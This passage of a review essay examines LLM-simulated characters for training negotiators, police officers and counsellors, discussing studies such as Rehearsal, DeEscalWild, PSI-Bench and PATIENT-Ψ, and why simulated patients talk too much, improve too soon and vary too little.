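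Some of the savings would probably have disappeared with a human landlord. In the scenario, the landlord would rather leave the flat empty than take less than $7,500. The ACE group's average was only $28 above that minimum, with a standard deviation of $659. With that average and spread, some prices must have been below the minimum, so the AI landlord accepted deals it should have refused. The designers knew GPT-4 gave in too easily, so they first gave it a minimum higher than the real one and lowered it during the conversation, but evidently this didn't always work.

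The general suggestions came from a method other researchers had designed to coach LLM negotiators. The method helped LLMs in this study too, reducing the average price simulated buyers paid for the car from $12,984 to $12,788, but it had no measurable benefit for people. The same could be true of PACE, the Nashville system for choosing practice calls, because its developers measured faster learning only in simulated trainees.

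Participants hardly noticed the difference ACE made, rating their own improvement at 4.34 out of 5 with ACE and 4.17 without feedback. The paper calls the difference among the three groups significant, but its P value is .08. In the CARE trial, by contrast, practice without feedback raised confidence but not skill.

### Arguing without threats

A disagreement with a boss or a flatmate is closer to police work than haggling is, because the other person may be angry. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for practising such conversations. It uses a theory that divides what people say in a conflict into three main kinds: talk about interests (what each side needs), rights (rules and fairness) and power (threats). Threats and appeals to rules tend to provoke more of the same, so the trainee should talk mainly about interests.

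When the trainee sends a message, GPT-4 first identifies the strategy behind it, then chooses the strategy the opponent would use in return, and then writes the opponent's reply. It also scores how likely the conflict is to calm down, from 1 to 5. The score starts at 1 and stays in the model's instructions, which helps keep the opponent angry until the trainee has made several cooperative moves.

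The trainee is also shown alternative messages and can "fast-forward" to see how the opponent would answer each one. For example, an employee who tells an angry customer that the shop doesn't take returns can compare the customer's reply with the one they would have got by asking what went wrong. This opponent's replies are meant to depend on how the trainee behaves, unlike those of CARE's clients, which were much the same whether or not the trainee showed empathy.

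Two of the researchers compared replies from the full system and simpler versions without knowing which version had written each reply. When GPT-4 had only the situation and the conversation so far, its characters began offering solutions before the trainee had proposed anything. When it had the score but no choice of strategy, the characters stayed angry whatever the trainee did. The simplest version was as convincing as the full system in the first three turns but much worse in the last three, so a designer who tests a character with only a few messages could easily miss the problem.

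#### What 40 people learned

Shaikh and colleagues recruited 40 people online, who all watched a four-minute video about the theory and could read a summary of it. Half then practised with Rehearsal, and the whole training was limited to 25 minutes. Afterwards, everyone argued by text with a researcher who didn't know who had practised, and each side sent ten messages.

People who had practised talked about interests 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 for those who hadn't, and made 2.9 proposals, compared with 1.5. They used threats once on average, compared with 2.9 times. The researchers emphasise a 67% fall in competitive tactics, but the increase in cooperation is better supported. They tested eight strategies separately, and the results for interests and proposals remain significant after correction for multiple tests, while those for threats and appeals to rules (P = .028 and .043)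 do not.

The researcher in the final argument retaliated against threats and softened after repeated cooperation, much as the simulated opponents had. This made the test fair between the groups, but it also rewarded the cooperation that Rehearsal teaches, which some real opponents would take as weakness. As in the SOPHIE trial, the comparison group had neither simulated practice nor feedback, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

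Two people who had practised sent only one message about interests in the final argument, although both did fairly well on a quiz about the theory. One explained that their opponent had been rude from the start and didn't deserve to win. Police officers will meet a lot of rudeness, so their training has to work for officers who react that way.

### Questioning suspects

A training trial with AI suspects comes closer to police work, though the interviewers were Chinese laypeople. In *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use of evidence*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) taught the interviewers to hold evidence back. The interviewer first asks the suspect to describe the day in their own words, then reveals the evidence in steps. For example, the interviewer might say that information places the suspect near the station before mentioning camera footage of the suspect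 inside it with a backpack. A liar who has already denied being there must either contradict the evidence or change the story.

The researchers randomly divided 78 interviewers into three groups of 26. One group received instruction, another received instruction and did two practice interviews with AI suspects, and the third had no training. Each interviewer then questioned a volunteer playing a suspect in a bombing case and judged whether that person was lying. The group that practised with AI was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for instruction alone and 46.2% for no training. The difference between the two trained groups narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .055).

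Practice with AI helped interviewers recognise people who were telling the truth, but not catch liars. Interviewers who had practised with AI believed all 13 truth-tellers, while those given only instruction believed six and those without training three. Each trained group identified ten of 13 liars, and the untrained group nine. The improvement would be valuable if it carried over to police work, where disbelieving an innocent suspect can do great harm.

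The reason for the improvement is unclear, because the AI group revealed evidence in steps no more often than the group that received only instruction. Both AI suspects were liars, supposed to deny everything until they faced strong evidence. Interviewers may have learned to recognise that pattern and trusted anyone who didn't show it. If so, they could misjudge a frightened innocent person who hides something embarrassing. A human experimenter also gave the interviewers feedback after each practice interview, so the improvement can't be attributed to the software alone.

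### Police de-escalation

De-escalation means calming a tense encounter so that officers don't need to use force. In 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington tested a spoken de-escalation simulator they had built using training materials from the Fort Worth police. An LLM plays a person in crisis, based on scenarios by experts. The software detects phrases that the experts listed as helpful or harmful, adjusts an emotional score, and changes the pitch and speed of the character's voice to match.

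Three officers each had one conversation with the AI character. They rated its logic at 6.67 out of 7 and its emotional realism at 5.75. But the conversations hardly tested the central idea, because officers used a listed helpful phrase before only two of the character's replies and never clearly used a harmful one. Of the other 24 replies, 75% were positive in tone, which seems too cheerful for someone in crisis. The character also took 4.3 seconds to answer on average, long enough that an officer might wonder whether the silence meant anything.

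*Beyond Human Actors* (2025) reports a test of AI characters in a virtual-reality headset with six officers. The officers found the characters fairly compliant, even those meant to be uncooperative. The paper also claims that race and gender bias fell by 50% on an implicit association test, which infers bias from how quickly people sort words and pictures. There was no comparison group, and scores on such a test may change simply because people are taking it again. Faster sorting is also weak evidence that officers will treat people more fairly in the street.

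A team including three of the researchers behind the Arlington simulator later trained small models on real encounters to make such characters less polite (*DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026). They collected transcripts of 1,500 encounters between police and civilians from videos on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. Before this training, a civilian played by one model answered an order to get out of a car with "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." Afterwards, the civilian replied "I ain't getting out!" and demanded to know the reason for the stop.

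A police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention expert rated the trained model 4.28 out of 5 across 12 scenarios, compared with 3.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model. The trained model also responded faster (0.38 seconds versus 3.5) and can run on portable equipment without an internet connection.

But people tend to post dramatic encounters, so a model trained on these videos may make ordinary stops seem more hostile than they are. In the main test, the officer's lines came from the original recording regardless of what the simulated civilian had just said, so the test can show that a reply sounds right but not whether a trainee could calm the character down. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that practice with these models improves officers' decisions or reduces the use of force.

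As with Sim911, removing names and places from the transcripts doesn't guarantee privacy, because the original videos are public and a distinctive sentence might be enough to find one.

Companies are already bringing AI characters into police training without waiting for better evidence. Police Magazine reports that MILO, which makes police simulators, sells them as an optional extra. Axon (2025) announced that police agencies were testing its own version and that it planned a general release late that year. I found no results from either product.

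Researchers can measure what officers do after training. Bodyswaps' *Scenario-Based Police Training*, a company blog, describes a randomised trial with 1,843 officers in Avon and Somerset, England. Scenario-based safety training made officers 10.9% less likely to use force in a given week. The trial doesn't show that AI characters would have the same effect, but a police force that buys them could run a similar trial.

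### Keeping a character angry

The officers' complaint about compliant characters matches what developers found when they built a role-play system for the US Department of Defense. *LLMs Can Talk, but Can They Behave?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Benton, Campbell and Riley of the company Design Interactive, describes the system, in which trainees practise emotionally charged conversations about violations of equal opportunity rules at work. The simulated people accepted apologies too quickly and drifted into cooperation or mediation. They could sound nervous for a moment but couldn't stay angry, defensive or domineering for a whole conversation.

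The developers address this by making the character's emotions depend on the trainee's performance. They used old training materials and expert advice to list the things a skilled trainee does that the software can observe. The system assesses the trainee against this list during the conversation, and the result determines how upset and resistant the character becomes. Further instructions discourage the LLM from pleasing the trainee. The character's emotional state also affects its voice and movements, and the character may hesitate or leave an answer unfinished.

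Suppose a woman has complained that a colleague mocks her accent, and her supervisor ignored the complaint for a month. The trainee playing the supervisor apologises and takes out a form. An ordinary LLM playing her might thank the trainee and start filling it in. Under the new design, the apology helps only a little because the trainee hasn't asked what happened during that month, so she stays angry and gives one-word answers. If the trainee asks and listens, she gradually calms down.

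This should teach more than a character who forgives everyone, but it depends on the software assessing the trainee's responses correctly. If it misses a good response, the character stays angry and the trainee concludes the response was wrong. That mistake is harder to spot than a bad written comment because it looks like an ordinary human reaction. Rehearsal has this weakness too, since it correctly identified the strategy in only 82% of test messages. Trainees could also start to believe that the right words always work, even though some people stay angry however well a supervisor behaves.

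The abstract contains no outcome figures, so it is unknown whether the characters now stay angry long enough or whether trainees handle real complaints better.

### Barricaded and suicidal people

Little of what ACE teaches about prices applies to a man who has locked himself in a bedroom with a gun. ACE's formulas work only with a number that can move up or down, and a negotiator can't compromise on whether the man lives. The negotiator also can't walk away and try someone else, as a car buyer can.

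Some of ACE's advice could do harm in a crisis negotiation. Its advice to buyers is to be firm rather than warm, to avoid apologising, and to mention that they have an alternative. Crisis negotiators rely mainly on active listening, which means showing the person that they have been heard and understood. An apology for an earlier misunderstanding may keep someone talking, and mentioning an alternative could sound like a threat to break down the door.

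Bargaining skills are more relevant when the person demands something, such as a phone call or a promise about how the police will treat him when he comes out. A negotiator then has to decide what to offer and how fast, and could usefully practise not giving everything away at once. Even so, participants in ACE's experiment lost nothing by conceding too much, because the money was imaginary.

Rehearsal's lesson that threats invite threats is a better fit. But its theory assumes that both sides can settle their dispute in good faith, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that dangerous conflicts may call for extra support or withdrawing. Someone who is psychotic or very drunk may not respond to a well-chosen message as GPT-4 predicts.

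The methods are the most likely to carry over. A trainee negotiator could review a transcript line by line, see a better version of a clumsy sentence, and replay the moment to find out how the person might have reacted. Crisis negotiators, rather than business schools, would have to supply the rules for judging those lines.

Some research on human-led training also rests on little evidence. *Talk Them and Walk Them* examines a three-day course in which Australian police negotiators teach de-escalation to ordinary officers, and draws on interviews with only eight people, three of whom teach the course. But a suitable test of negotiating skill has existed for two decades. *Development and Validation of a Role-Play Test for Assessing Crisis (Hostage) Negotiation Skills* (Van Hasselt, Baker and colleagues, 2005) examined how well a set of role-plays could distinguish expert negotiators from non-experts.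 Researchers could give half of a group of new negotiators an AI opponent to practise with, then use the role-plays to see whether that half performed more like the experts than the other half did.

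## How simulated patients differ from real ones

The police officers who tried AI characters found them too compliant, and some clinicians noticed SOPHIE's stock phrases. Other researchers have compared simulated patients with people and found that the simulated ones usually talk too much, understand themselves too well and feel better too soon. They also resemble one another more than real patients do, which is harder to notice because no single transcript shows it.

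Suppose ten trainees each talk to a different simulated client with depression. Their supervisor reads one transcript, in which the client, a teacher, sleeps badly, has no appetite, can't concentrate, feels worthless and has lost interest in her friends. This is realistic, because some people with depression have all these symptoms. But if the other nine clients have them all too, none of the trainees will practice with someone who feels worthless but sleeps soundly. A check of fidelity should therefore test both whether each conversation sounds like a real person and whether the whole set of simulated clients varies as much as a set of real people.

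### Talking too much and improving too soon

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,398 human conversations about depression and had seven LLMs play the people in them, using two simulation frameworks. One, PATIENT-Ψ, builds each persona from the patient's beliefs, emotions and behaviour, as cognitive behavioural therapy describes them. The other, Roleplay-doh, is the method CARE's designers used to turn experts' criticisms into rules. Another LLM played the counsellor, and each conversation ran for up to 16 patient messages.

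An LLM then sorted the patients' messages into stages. In the "problem" stage, the patient is stuck in distress. In "transition" they begin to reflect, and in "change" they reach a new understanding or make a plan. Simulated patients left the problem stage at about the third message, while over 40% of the human speakers were still in it at every point up to the sixteenth message. Simulated patients' mood also started negative and turned positive within a few messages. Human moods were more mixed, and between 30% and 50% of people sounded neutral at any given point.

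A simulated client whose partner has left might say, after two kind questions, that she has been blaming herself unfairly and will call a friend tonight. The trainee may conclude that two kind questions are usually enough. When a real client is still repeating the same complaint half an hour later, the trainee may think they have failed or start pushing solutions.

Simulated patients improve faster partly because they write longer messages. Human speakers averaged 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the model and framework. Sixteen human messages add up to about 290 words. In ten of the 14 model-framework combinations, the average simulated patient had written more than that by the third message. Simulated patients may not improve so much faster than people when progress is measured by words instead of messages. But a trainee gets one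 chance to respond after each message, so a patient who covers everything in three messages still gives the trainee little practice.

The counsellors may also explain some of the difference. The human speakers were talking to people, while the simulated ones were talking to an LLM, which may have steered them towards solutions. Hoang and colleagues got consistent results with a second LLM as the counsellor, but that LLM could have done the same.

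Most of the simulated patients also used a richer vocabulary than the human speakers, and they differed much less from one another. The researchers measured the average number of words a speaker used before repetition reduced the share of different words to 72%. Human speakers averaged 66 words, with a standard deviation of 24. The simulated groups averaged between 58 and 118, with standard deviations of only 7 to 10. Some of the variation among human speakers is probably noise, because they wrote far less and the measure is less stable for short texts.

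A trainee who practises with such fluent clients may not learn to draw someone out. The Trevor Project's much older simulator was arguably better practice for that, because its client Drew could answer a question with "sorry, idk :/".

To check the benchmark, 20 mental health professionals read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the more realistic one. In about 92% of pairs, the majority chose the system that PSI-Bench had ranked higher. They described the less realistic patients as too polished, and said real patients rarely explain themselves so well early on. This supports the broad ranking, but the two systems in each pair were always at least four places apart, and the professionals saw only the first three patient messages, so their choices can't confirm what happens by the sixteenth. They did separately label messages by stage, and the LLM's labels matched the majority's 80%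 of the time.

The human conversations are a bigger weakness. In 923 of the 1,398, crowd workers chatted online as help-seekers and supporters, and the rest came from two collections of counselling transcripts. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they used crowd-sourced or acted conversations because privacy rules make recordings of real therapy hard to obtain. People typing to a stranger online have their own reasons to be brief, so 18 words is a poor target for a simulated patient who speaks in a consulting room.

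#### Length is the easy part

Some LLMs give replies about as long as those of human actors playing patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten LLMs the clinician's questions from 21 practice consultations about breathing problems and compared their replies with the actors'. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o averaged 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 and the older Mixtral 8x7B almost 90.

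All ten models also used fewer interjections, such as fillers and signs of hesitation, and a more varied vocabulary than the actors did. Their replies stuck more closely to the question. An actor who is asked about a cough may mention that his wife is worried, and the trainee has to decide whether to follow that up or return to the cough. Trainees get less practice at this with a patient who answers only what they ask.

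No model matched the actors on every measure, so a developer who corrects the length may still have a patient who sounds wrong. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) reports that evaluations repeatedly find that AI patients speak fluently but learners don't relate to them as they would to a person.

### Staying in role

A simulated client should also stay in character when a trainee says something unexpected. Rudolph and colleagues tested this with VirCo, the German platform for online counsellors. They prepared 164 conversations, each ending with a counsellor's message for the client to answer. In 110, this was a question about the client or about something already discussed. The other 54 ended with something a client wouldn't expect. One counsellor asked what the longest river in the world was. Another suggested that a mother lock up her son until he told the truth about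 drugs, and another told the client not to waste their time.

Three human raters judged that 85% to 95% of the simulated client's replies fitted the conversation and 80% to 90% fitted the persona. This is impressive for Vicuna-13B, a small model now several generations old. But the figures combine replies to ordinary and unexpected messages, so the client may have done worse on the unexpected ones. Each test also covered only one reply, so the figures don't show whether the client can handle several unexpected messages in the same conversation.

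A reply can also fit the persona and still teach the trainee the wrong thing. When a counsellor told a simulated client to leave the chat if counselling didn't help, the client answered, "Okay, thanks for the help." All the raters found this lacking in emotion. A real client might have been hurt or angry, or might have left without a word, but this reply gives the trainee no sign that the remark could do harm.

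GPT-4 also rated the replies and accepted only about 70% as fitting the conversation. It often marked the client down for the counsellor's bad behaviour. Such errors matter because developers often use LLMs to judge simulated patients cheaply. *PatientHub* (2026) warns that LLMs' fidelity scores can correlate only weakly, or even negatively, with experts' ratings. A developer who relied on such scores could make a simulated patient worse while the scores improved.

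#### Consistent but too ill

A model can stay in role throughout and still portray a patient inaccurately. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested six models using published descriptions of five people with eating disorders. Each model wrote about each person's life in the first person, then filled in a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. The researchers left the real people's scores out of the descriptions and compared the models' answers with those scores.

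The answers hardly varied. Across 50 repetitions, 30% of the questions got the same answer every time. When the researchers extended the task to a nine-exchange conversation, scores rose slightly for four of the five models, by at most 0.22 points.

But the scores were too high. The most severely ill person's actual score was 5.25, and the models gave between 4.91 and 5.68. The least severely ill person's was 2.64, but the models gave between 4.08 and 5.37. The models' scores differed between cases on behaviour such as restricting food, but were extreme for nearly everyone on unhappiness with their body. Haase and colleagues call this a "missing middle". A trainee who has practised only with extreme cases may fail to recognise a moderate eating disorder or to take it seriously.

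Giving a model the person's whole history instead of just a diagnosis and some basic facts made little difference, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in scores. The models seem to have responded mainly to the diagnosis. Five cases are too few to show how large the error is for eating disorders in general, but all six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, overestimated severity on average.

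### The same score, but fewer kinds of patient

A simulated patient may have the right overall severity but unrealistic symptoms. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests this with several questionnaires, chiefly the PHQ-9, which clinicians use to measure depression. Patients report how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks: loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, appetite problems, feeling like a failure, poor concentration, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27.

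Imagine three people who each score 18, which counts as moderately severe:

- Ana answers 2 to all nine questions.
- Ben answers 3 to six questions, and 0 to those about appetite, concentration and thoughts of death.
- Carla also answers 3 to six questions, but her 0s are for sleep, tiredness and feeling like a failure.

Ana, Ben and Carla each score 18 on a nine-question survey. Ana answers 2 to every question, while Ben and Carla each answer 3 to six questions and 0 to the other three, with their 0s on different questions. If we measure the difference between two patients by adding up the differences between their answers, Ana and Ben differ by 12, and Ben and Carla differ by 18. There are 84 ways to arrange six 3s and three 0s, but only one way to answer 2 to everything. A simulator that produces only patients like Ana can therefore get every total right and still leave out most kinds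 of patient.

The simulated patients were much like Ana. Real people with totals from 15 to 24 differed from others with the same total by about 7 points on average. For simulated patients, the average ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, depending on the model. Nearly all the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with roughly half of real people with the same totals. Across all the questionnaires, which also covered anxiety, trauma and other conditions, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents.

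The study tested 17 models. Eight came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini) and three from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite). The other six were Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. The study did not test the strongest models on sale in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do better. But larger models in the study were not reliably more varied than smaller ones, and extra reasoning didn't remove the problem, so upgrading may not fix it.

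#### Why the answers are so alike

The proposed explanation is that most personas give the model too little information. If a persona specifies only moderate depression, the model answers every question as a typical patient with moderate depression would, so two simulated patients with that persona can differ only by chance.

The study measures this chance in bits. A coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a question with four equally likely answers has two. The models' answers averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits per question, depending on the model, while those of real people with the same totals averaged between 1.15 and 1.51. Over nine questions, an average of 0.73 bits is equivalent to at most 2^(9 × 0.73), or about 95, equally likely sets of answers. At 1.51 bits, the limit is over 12,000.

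Simulated patients also scored higher than their stated severity implied. Those with "mild" depression had a median total of 12, which is in the moderate range, and those with "moderate" depression had a median of 17. This is partly a matter of wording, since a clinician might diagnose mild depression in someone who scores above the questionnaire's mild range. But it would still confuse a trainee who correctly rated a patient as moderate and then found "mild" in the answer key.

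#### People who fake an illness do better

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient produces a character like Ana. To test this, the study used university students' existing answers to a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. Sixty-nine of the students had been injured, and researchers had asked another 39, who had not, to fake an injury to get a discount on their tuition fees.

The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be due to chance. The 17 models, playing an injured student, did so at most 0.37 times as often. People who fake an illness apparently know that a convincing patient doesn't have every symptom. There were only 39 fakers, and they filled in a form rather than holding a conversation. Still, the result suggests that an actor or a classmate may portray a more realistic mix of symptoms than an LLM with a short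 persona.

#### What adds variety

Several changes to the instructions restored some of the variation, but none restored all of it. The table shows the median for seven models, as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same totals.

| What the model received | Variation on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|
| One line stating the severity | 16% |
| The same, with a biography | 23% |
| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% |
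| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| Detailed personas written with clinical psychologists | 41% |
| Five real people's answers as examples | 48% |

The biography added little because it gave a name, age, job and source of stress, but no symptoms. Many designers put their effort into this kind of background, which makes a client more interesting to talk to but doesn't change which symptoms they have.

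Giving the model one real person's symptoms worked better. In a separate test, simulated patients answered a scripted interview question about each PHQ-9 symptom. When the persona specified only a severity, an LLM rater found the first eight symptoms in at least 97.5% of the interviews. When the model received a real person's nine answers as private background, the interviews recovered between half and two thirds of the variation in those answers. Some of the variation was lost because the models exaggerated. When a symptom was present on "several days", human raters judged it to be more frequent than that in 75% of cases.

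Simulated patients given only a severity level had nearly every symptom, so a trainee who assumed they had them all would almost never be wrong. Simulated patients given real profiles lacked about 19% of the first eight symptoms, so the trainee would have to ask. Asking matters with real clients because someone who is hopeless but sleeps and eats normally may need different help from someone who is exhausted, and a counsellor who assumes the usual symptoms won't find out which of them they are helping.

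A designer can fix this with little effort by sampling profiles from public survey data or by writing into each persona which symptoms the client does not have. This is easier for a course with 20 or 30 simulated clients than for a system that generates new ones on demand, because a teacher can check that the clients in a small set differ from one another.

### Which patients become severely ill

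Variety also includes which groups of people have which problems. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models to answer a depression questionnaire as people from 120 demographic groups, each defined by a combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about thoughts of death. Keough compared the resulting 28,800 sets of answers with American survey data.

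The simulated people were believable as individuals but not as a population. Of those with raised scores, 97.3% had low mood or loss of interest, and a diagnosis of depression requires at least one of these symptoms. Excluding transgender personas, for whom there was no comparable survey data, 18% reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Yet none of the 14,400 sets of answers from these personas indicated severe depression, while the rate among real adults would have produced about 85. Sixteen transgender personas did score as severe.

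The difference between Black and white adults also changed in the simulations. In the survey data, Black adults scored higher by 0.33 points out of 24. In the simulations, they scored 0.13 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

The high average matters less for training than for research, since counsellors mostly meet people who have sought help and not a cross-section of the public. The missing severe cases are also easy to restore, as models in *The Average Patient* had a median total of 25 out of 27 when their persona specified severe depression. But a designer who gives only demographic details, hoping for a realistic range of clients, could end up with a set in which the only severely depressed people are transgender. Trainees might then expect severe illness in transgender clients and overlook it in others. As with the labels for vulnerable callers in Nashville,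 a designer who uses demographic details has to decide separately what is wrong with the person.

### What has been seen in trainees

Most of these harms to trainees are inferences from how simulated patients behave, but one study also looked at the trainees. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, a 2025 conference paper by Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, analysed 64 practice chats in which one student played the client for another, and 74 in which the LLM Mixtral 8x7B played the same cases. A classifier labelled each sentence by its purpose.

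| Purpose of sentence | With a human client | With an LLM client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explores or clarifies the problem | 59% | 45% |
| Client works on a solution | 11% | 18% |
| Client closes the conversation | 6% | 12% |
| Trainee reflects or clarifies facts | 26% | 36% |
| Trainee organises the conversation | 23% | 12% |

The client spent less time on the problem and more on solutions, which fits the pattern in PSI-Bench. With human clients, the trainees put more effort into keeping the chat in order, for example by explaining that it would last an hour or suggesting that the two take turns to write. They also asked more detailed follow-up questions, such as how a person had joined the client's circle of friends. An LLM client waits for each message and answers it, so trainees have less need to manage the conversation. Those who practise only with software may be unprepared for a client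 who sends several messages while they are still typing.

The LLM may not have caused all of these differences. Rudolph and colleagues didn't assign students at random, the two kinds of chat took place on different platforms, and some students who practised with the LLM came from another university. Mixtral is also an old model. The study recorded only what trainees did during practice, so it can't show whether they carried the habit into later conversations.

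Empathy declined among CARE's novices who practised without feedback. This is stronger evidence of a harmful effect because the researchers measured it after the practice and in a randomised trial, although the cause of the decline is uncertain.

No study has tested whether simulated patients who improve quickly make trainees impatient, whether fluent ones leave trainees unable to draw people out, or whether uniform ones teach trainees to assume symptoms. Fluency is less worrying than uniformity, because trainees have talked to people all their lives, know that few of them speak in polished paragraphs, and may discount that defect without help. A beginner who has never met anyone with an eating disorder has nothing to compare the simulated patient with, and is more likely to believe that every case is as severe as the simulated one.

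## Making simulated clients withhold, resist and vary

Most developers build simulated clients on general-purpose assistants, which are trained to give helpful, agreeable and clear answers. That training suits them badly to the role, because a real client may mutter "whatever" and change the subject. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) describes a bias towards positivity and towards doing what the user asks. A trainee's suggestion looks much like a user's request, so the simulated client tends to accept it.

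Safety training adds another limit. Depressed people may talk about harming themselves, or insist against all the evidence that everyone despises them. In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to be positive, supportive and safe can't fully reproduce this kind of talk, however carefully someone words the instructions. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety-trained models also play fictional villains unconvincingly. The Trevor Project's early client ran on GPT-2, which had never been trained as an assistant, and this may be one reason it could be so unforthcoming.

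Telling the model to be difficult only partly works. The talking avatar in *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* has a setting for resistance, but the two psychologists who tried it still found the patient too cooperative at times. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts complained that an agreeable, polished client gave helpers little chance to practise setting boundaries or repairing a misunderstanding.

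Liu and colleagues instead retrained a small model on 3,042 human conversations related to depression, then on 250 comparisons in which mental health professionals chose between two replies. The result sounded more authentic than a carefully instructed GPT-4o. Most developers don't have such data, so they keep the general model and change its input.

### Roleplay-doh: turning complaints into rules

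Experienced counsellors can usually tell what is wrong with a simulated client, but few know how to write instructions for an LLM. Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Roleplay-doh*, designed a tool that does the writing for them. The counsellor describes a challenging client they remember and starts chatting with a GPT-4 version. The tool then works as follows:

1. The counsellor criticises, praises or rewrites a reply.
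2. An LLM turns the comment into a general rule, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation.
3. When the client next has to speak, GPT-4 drafts a reply, and the software breaks the rules into yes/no questions. A rule to use short sentences and avoid the word "anxious" becomes two questions.
4. The LLM adds questions about whether the draft fits the conversation, and skips any that don't apply. The rule about encouragement matters only if the counsellor has just been encouraging.
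5. If any answer is no, the LLM rewrites the draft.

The researchers added the checks after finding that 55 of 276 replies in early tests broke a rule or sounded wrong in context. They later tried the checks on 40 replies with such faults. Counsellors thought the checked version followed the rules better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%, and saw no difference in the other 60%, so the checks help but leave many faults in place.

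In the main study, 25 counselling experts each made one client from a written description and another with rules added. Some had described their client as "reluctant" or "not talkative", but without rules the client talked freely. Adding rules raised the experts' authenticity ratings from 5.24 to 6.04 out of 7.

These experts knew which client followed their own rules. When five of them judged transcripts without knowing which version they were reading, the gain in authenticity shrank to 0.31. They also rated how much the client challenged the counsellor, which was only 2.13 out of 7 without the rules and rose by a non-significant 0.22 with them.

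The method produces varied clients because each expert remembers a different person. Some rules called for concise, direct answers and others for confused, conflicted ones. Twelve clients had rules to ask for advice, while three had rules not to look for solutions. A single designer writing one set of rules for every client would probably have lost these differences.

### PATIENT-Ψ: building a client from beliefs

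In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), therapists try to change the thoughts and habits that keep a patient distressed. They learn to draw a diagram that connects the patient's history and deepest beliefs to the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions in a particular situation. For example, a woman whose parents mocked her mistakes may believe she is helpless and follow the rule that it is safer not to try. When her manager asks her to give a talk, she thinks she will freeze, feels anxious and calls in sick.

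*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a diagram of this kind for each simulated patient. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 diagrams based on summaries of therapy transcripts. The trainee talks to the patient, tries to reconstruct the diagram, and compares it with the original. This gives the trainee specific feedback without a supervisor, and all 20 experts who tested the system wanted to keep it.

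Trainees also choose how the patient talks. A "plain" patient is direct and meant to be the easiest. The others are upset, reserved, long-winded, prone to digress, or too eager to please.

The patients' problems range from family conflict to money, but their beliefs vary less. Ninety-four of the 106 believe they are helpless, so a trainee who wrote "helpless" every time would usually be right. Using real symptom profiles, the remedy suggested earlier for uniform patients, would not fix this because the profiles vary the symptoms and leave the beliefs behind them unchanged.

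The experts found PATIENT-Ψ 1.3 points more realistic, on a scale from −2 to 2, than GPT-4 given only a general description of depression or anxiety, which is a weak baseline. One said that talking to the plain GPT-4 patient was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". Thirteen trainees felt PATIENT-Ψ improved their skills, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether it did.

Making a patient's diagram easier to work out can also make the patient less realistic. One expert wanted more emotion words to show what the patient felt, but another, who worked with people from prisons, said these clients tend not to use such words at all.

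PATIENT-Ψ has two weaknesses in making clients hold back. The chosen style stays the same however the trainee behaves, so an upset patient has no particular reason to calm down when someone listens well. GPT-4 also has the whole diagram from the first message and may reveal any of it. In the comparison by Hoang and colleagues, the simulated patients that improved too soon were built with PATIENT-Ψ or Roleplay-doh, so neither method solves the problem.

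### PatientAct: making the trainee earn the memory

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that keeps sensitive memories from the LLM until the client trusts the therapist enough to share them. The client's basic situation is always in the LLM's instructions. The software stores the sensitive memories as separate items, each with a list of related topics and the level of trust needed to disclose it. Trust runs from 1 (refuses to engage) to 4 (fully open) and starts at 2.5.

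One published profile describes Sofia Ramirez, a student who works part-time in food service and has been sleeping badly and crying. When she was 13, she told a caregiver that she felt overwhelmed, and the caregiver called her dramatic. Suppose this memory requires a trust level of 3.5, and the therapist asks early on whether she has ever told anyone at home how bad things get.

The question matches the memory's topics, but trust is only 2.5, so the software blocks the memory. It then selects an emotional reaction, such as "scared", and a behaviour, in this case resistance. Resistance can take seven forms, including very short answers, hostility, changing the subject and agreeing without meaning it. The LLM receives these directions but not the memory. Sofia might say, "I don't know. Mostly I'm just behind at school."

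After each exchange, an LLM decides whether trust should stay the same, or rise or fall by 0.25 or 0.5. The conversation might continue like this:

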